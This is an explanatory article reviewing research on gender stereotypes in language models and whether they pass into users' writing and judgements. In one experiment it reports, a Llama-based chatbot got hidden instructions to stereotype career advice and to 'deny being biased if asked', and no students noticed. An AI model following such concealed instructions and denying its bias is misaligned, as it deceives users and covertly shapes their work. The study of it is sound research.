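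Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models in the spring of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2. All eight associated boys with science. On average, the models also linked women with the home and with words for powerlessness. Larger models tended to have higher scores. The researchers suggest that larger models retained associations that later training erased from smaller ones. But small models may instead have done the task less consistently, which would also lower their scores, because assigning the labels at random gives a score of about 0.

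In a third test, GPT-4 invented profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. The bias was weaker when the model considered one person at a time. When asked about a female student on her own, GPT-4 approved of her studying science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%.

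This difference between comparing and judging alone affects how to interpret the result. In the word test, GPT-4 couldn't answer "either", so a slight leaning was enough to decide every pair. The word scores did predict the decisions. Going from no association to a perfect one multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, which would raise an even chance to about 73%. But for this analysis, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so after pairing Julia with weddings, it might well have done so again to keep its text consistent.

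These tests also don't show that later training hid the stereotypes, since all the models had already been through it. Bai and colleagues present their explanations as hypotheses. One is that people who give feedback usually choose between two answers, which may strengthen bias in comparisons. When they had GPT-4 check its own answers, it largely failed to detect any bias, which suggests a simpler reason why subtle stereotypes survive. An answer that has Julia lead a wedding workshop is unobjectionable on its own, and the bias becomes visible only when someone counts how often Ben is given one.

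Newer models also show the contrast between direct and indirect tests. Kazemi and colleagues included GPT-5.1 when they compared models' direct answers with scripts. The hidden pattern doesn't always favour men. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) found that GPT-4 was more willing to accept violence by a woman against a man than by a man against a woman, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The bias disappeared when they asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations. They connect the bias with efforts at inclusivity. If they are right, later training can create new biases as well as hide old ones.

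Users may also help keep the stereotypes in place. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* describes a test of a career recommender whose developers had removed the influence of gender. Users preferred the biased version and rated suggestions significantly lower when they went against gender stereotypes. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings would unintentionally teach it to stereotype.

### Are chatbots more biased than people?

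A model could copy, weaken or exaggerate people's stereotypes. Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck published a direct comparison of ChatGPT and people in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in 2026, covering warmth and competence in ratings, stories and images. According to Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, they found that gender-stereotypical differences were larger in ChatGPT's output than in content made by people. Lee's summary doesn't give effect sizes or the versions of ChatGPT, or separate the stories from the images, so it doesn't show how much more stereotyped ChatGPT's writing was or whether the finding applies to current models.

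Results of other comparisons between models and people vary by task. Models were much less likely than people to make an animal female. In reviews of professors, three models showed a wider gender gap in agency than students did, but the students were describing real teachers.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Ariyan Hossain and three colleagues at Brac University in Dhaka compared career plans that students wrote without a chatbot with plans that a model wrote alone for the same invented graduates. Agentic sentences were 11.7 percentage points more common in the students' plans for men than in their plans for women, while the gap in the model's plans was 1.9 points. But the model had instructions to avoid bias and stereotypical jobs, which ordinary users rarely give, so its plans don't show how a chatbot would write by default.

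### Students writing with a biased chatbot

The study's main purpose was to see whether a chatbot's bias passes into what people write with it. The 123 participants (89 men and 34 women) were undergraduates at an English-medium university, mostly in their final year, with an average age of 23. Each wrote one plan of at least 200 words, naming a career for a recent graduate and describing the graduate's strengths, preferred way of working and likely challenges.

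The researchers prepared four short biographies, each in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Every biography had two agentic experiences, such as winning a hackathon, and two communal ones, such as tutoring first-year students. The researchers randomly assigned students to write without AI, with a neutral chatbot or with a biased one. Both chatbots ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and students using them had to send 3 to 15 prompts.

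The researchers made the biased chatbot by giving it hidden instructions that described men as naturally ambitious and women as naturally supportive. The instructions also told it to suggest stereotyped jobs for each and to "deny being biased if asked". Before involving any students, the researchers had the model write 1,600 plans on its own to check that the two sets of instructions had the intended effect. They measured agency with the classifier that Wan and Chang had trained, and called a job male-typed or female-typed if men or women, respectively, held more than 60% of such jobs in the United States.

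| Who wrote the plans | Agentic sentences, plans for men | Agentic sentences, plans for women | Careers that fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, neutral | 61.0% | 59.1% | 35.1% |
| Model alone, biased | 63.1% | 28.8% | 74.0% |
| Students without AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| Students with neutral chatbot | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
| Students with biased chatbot | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

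In the last column, a career counts only if it is male-typed for a man or female-typed for a woman. A model that gave everyone a male-typed job would therefore score 50%, even though it treated women and men alike. The neutral model's 35.1% is the average of the 67.5% of men it gave male-typed jobs and the 2.8% of women it gave female-typed jobs. It also gave male-typed jobs to 67.5% of the women, so its low score doesn't mean that its choice of jobs was balanced.

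Much of the difference between the two chatbots appeared in the students' writing. In the model's own plans, the biased instructions widened the agency gap from 1.9 to 34.3 points. In the students' plans, the gap was 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and 24.2 with the biased one, an increase about 65% as large as the model's. For stereotyped careers, the figure was about 83%. Most of the change in agency was in plans for women, in which students who used the biased chatbot wrote less about initiative and achievement.

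The evidence is a little weaker when the biased chatbot is compared with writing without AI. Students without AI already had a gap of 11.7 points, so the biased chatbot added 12.5. With about 20 plans in each group, the published averages and spreads give that increase a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 27 points. Two narrower comparisons support an effect. Plans for women were significantly less agentic with the biased chatbot than without AI (p = 0.037), and stereotyped careers were significantly more common (p = 0.024). The drop from 45.0% without AI to 39.0% with the neutral chatbot could easily be chance.

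None of the 83 students who used a chatbot reported anything unusual about its suggestions, though they knew it had influenced them. Those with the biased version rated its influence on their writing at 3.90 out of 5, close to the 4.07 in the neutral group. They couldn't see the direction of that influence because each student wrote about only one person, and counselling is a sensible career for a woman who has tutored other students.

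The researchers suggest that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" this way, but their experiment doesn't show this. Students could have the chatbot draft the plan and then edit it, so stereotyped sentences could reach the final text without changing anyone's mind. To find out whether students had absorbed the stereotype, the researchers would have needed to ask them to write another plan later, without the chatbot.

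The bias was also far stronger than published audits suggest it is in an ordinary chatbot. The agency gap in the biased model's own plans had a Cohen's d of 1.90, compared with about 0.27 in ChatGPT's reference letters from 2023. If people pass on a similar share of a weak bias, the resulting gap would be much too small for this experiment, which could reliably detect only gaps of about d = 0.9 or more.

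Earlier studies summarised in *Contaminated Collaboration* fit the idea that transfer depends on the assistant. In 2023, Wambsganss and colleagues found no transfer in German peer reviews, but their assistant had no measurable gender bias. In 2026, Baumler and Daumé found that biased word suggestions made co-written stories more stereotyped, while suggestions against the stereotype did not cancel people's existing tendencies.

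### Judging strangers with advice from AI

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) measured people's own stereotyping before giving them advice. In four experiments, 782 people saw photographs of strangers and chose traits that fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored each of the 48 traits for how strongly it was associated with women or men. Each participant's stereotyping score was the difference between the average scores of the traits they chose for male and female faces.

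After viewing 24 faces, participants saw 24 new ones with recommendations they believed came from an AI. These were just highlighted traits in the first two experiments, and descriptions GPT-3.5 had written around traits chosen by the researchers in the others. Stereotyped recommendations increased participants' stereotyping beyond its starting level. Recommendations against the stereotype eliminated and effectively reversed it, though they had less influence than the stereotyped ones. GPT-3.5's longer descriptions made the recommendations against stereotypes more persuasive.

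This is better evidence of influence than a jointly written essay, because participants made every choice themselves and could ignore the advice. But they chose while the advice was on the screen, so a participant who accepted "caring" for a woman's face may have been saving effort. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted until the next day. The advice was also deliberately one-sided, and all the faces were of young white adults.

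People may be less guarded with an AI than with another person. Preliminary findings from a project funded by the research institute bidt suggest that people see AI systems as fairer than human creators of text and images, but also think AI content should be checked more carefully. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. An algorithm trained on their slightly biased answers exaggerated the bias, and new participants became more biased after seeing its answers. The same exchange between people had no such effect. Gross argues that generated text shapes gender norms through a similar loop on a larger scale, but this experiment tested judgements of emotion instead of gender and used an image classifier instead of a chatbot.

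### What would show lasting harm to children

As In-Mind points out, researchers know much more about what AI models produce than about how it affects users. The gap is widest for children. The students in Dhaka were adults who spent one session planning somebody else's career with a chatbot instructed to stereotype, which is very different from a five-year-old hearing a slightly warmer story every night. Children may be easier to influence than final-year students, and the effects of repeated stories could add up. But a difference of half a word per story may equally have little effect compared with everything else a child hears from family, friends and television.

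A convincing study would randomly assign families to different bedtime stories for several months. One group could get a chatbot's ordinary stories, and another could get stories from the same chatbot with the child's gender removed from the prompt and the heroes' traits and activities balanced. A third group could get popular printed books, to test whether the chatbot's stories were any worse than what parents already read aloud. Using ordinary chatbot stories would avoid exposing children to more stereotyping than they might get anyway.

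Interviewers who didn't know which group a child was in would ask who can be a nurse or an engineer, and what the child would like to try. They would ask before the stories began, when they ended and perhaps a year later. A difference between the groups that appeared only when the stories ended would show a short-term effect, and a difference a year later would be evidence of a lasting one. To call the effect harmful, the researchers would also need to show that it narrowed what children were willing to try, since a girl can learn that most engineers are men and still want to become an engineer.

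Such a study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16/d² children. That is 400 per group for d = 0.2 and 1,600 for d = 0.1, before allowing for families who drop out. With 20 children per group, as in the student experiment, a null result would be almost no evidence against effects this small.

A study of teenagers could measure an actual decision. Schools could randomly assign pupils to get career suggestions from a chatbot that knows their names or from one that doesn't, then compare which subjects girls and boys choose the following year.
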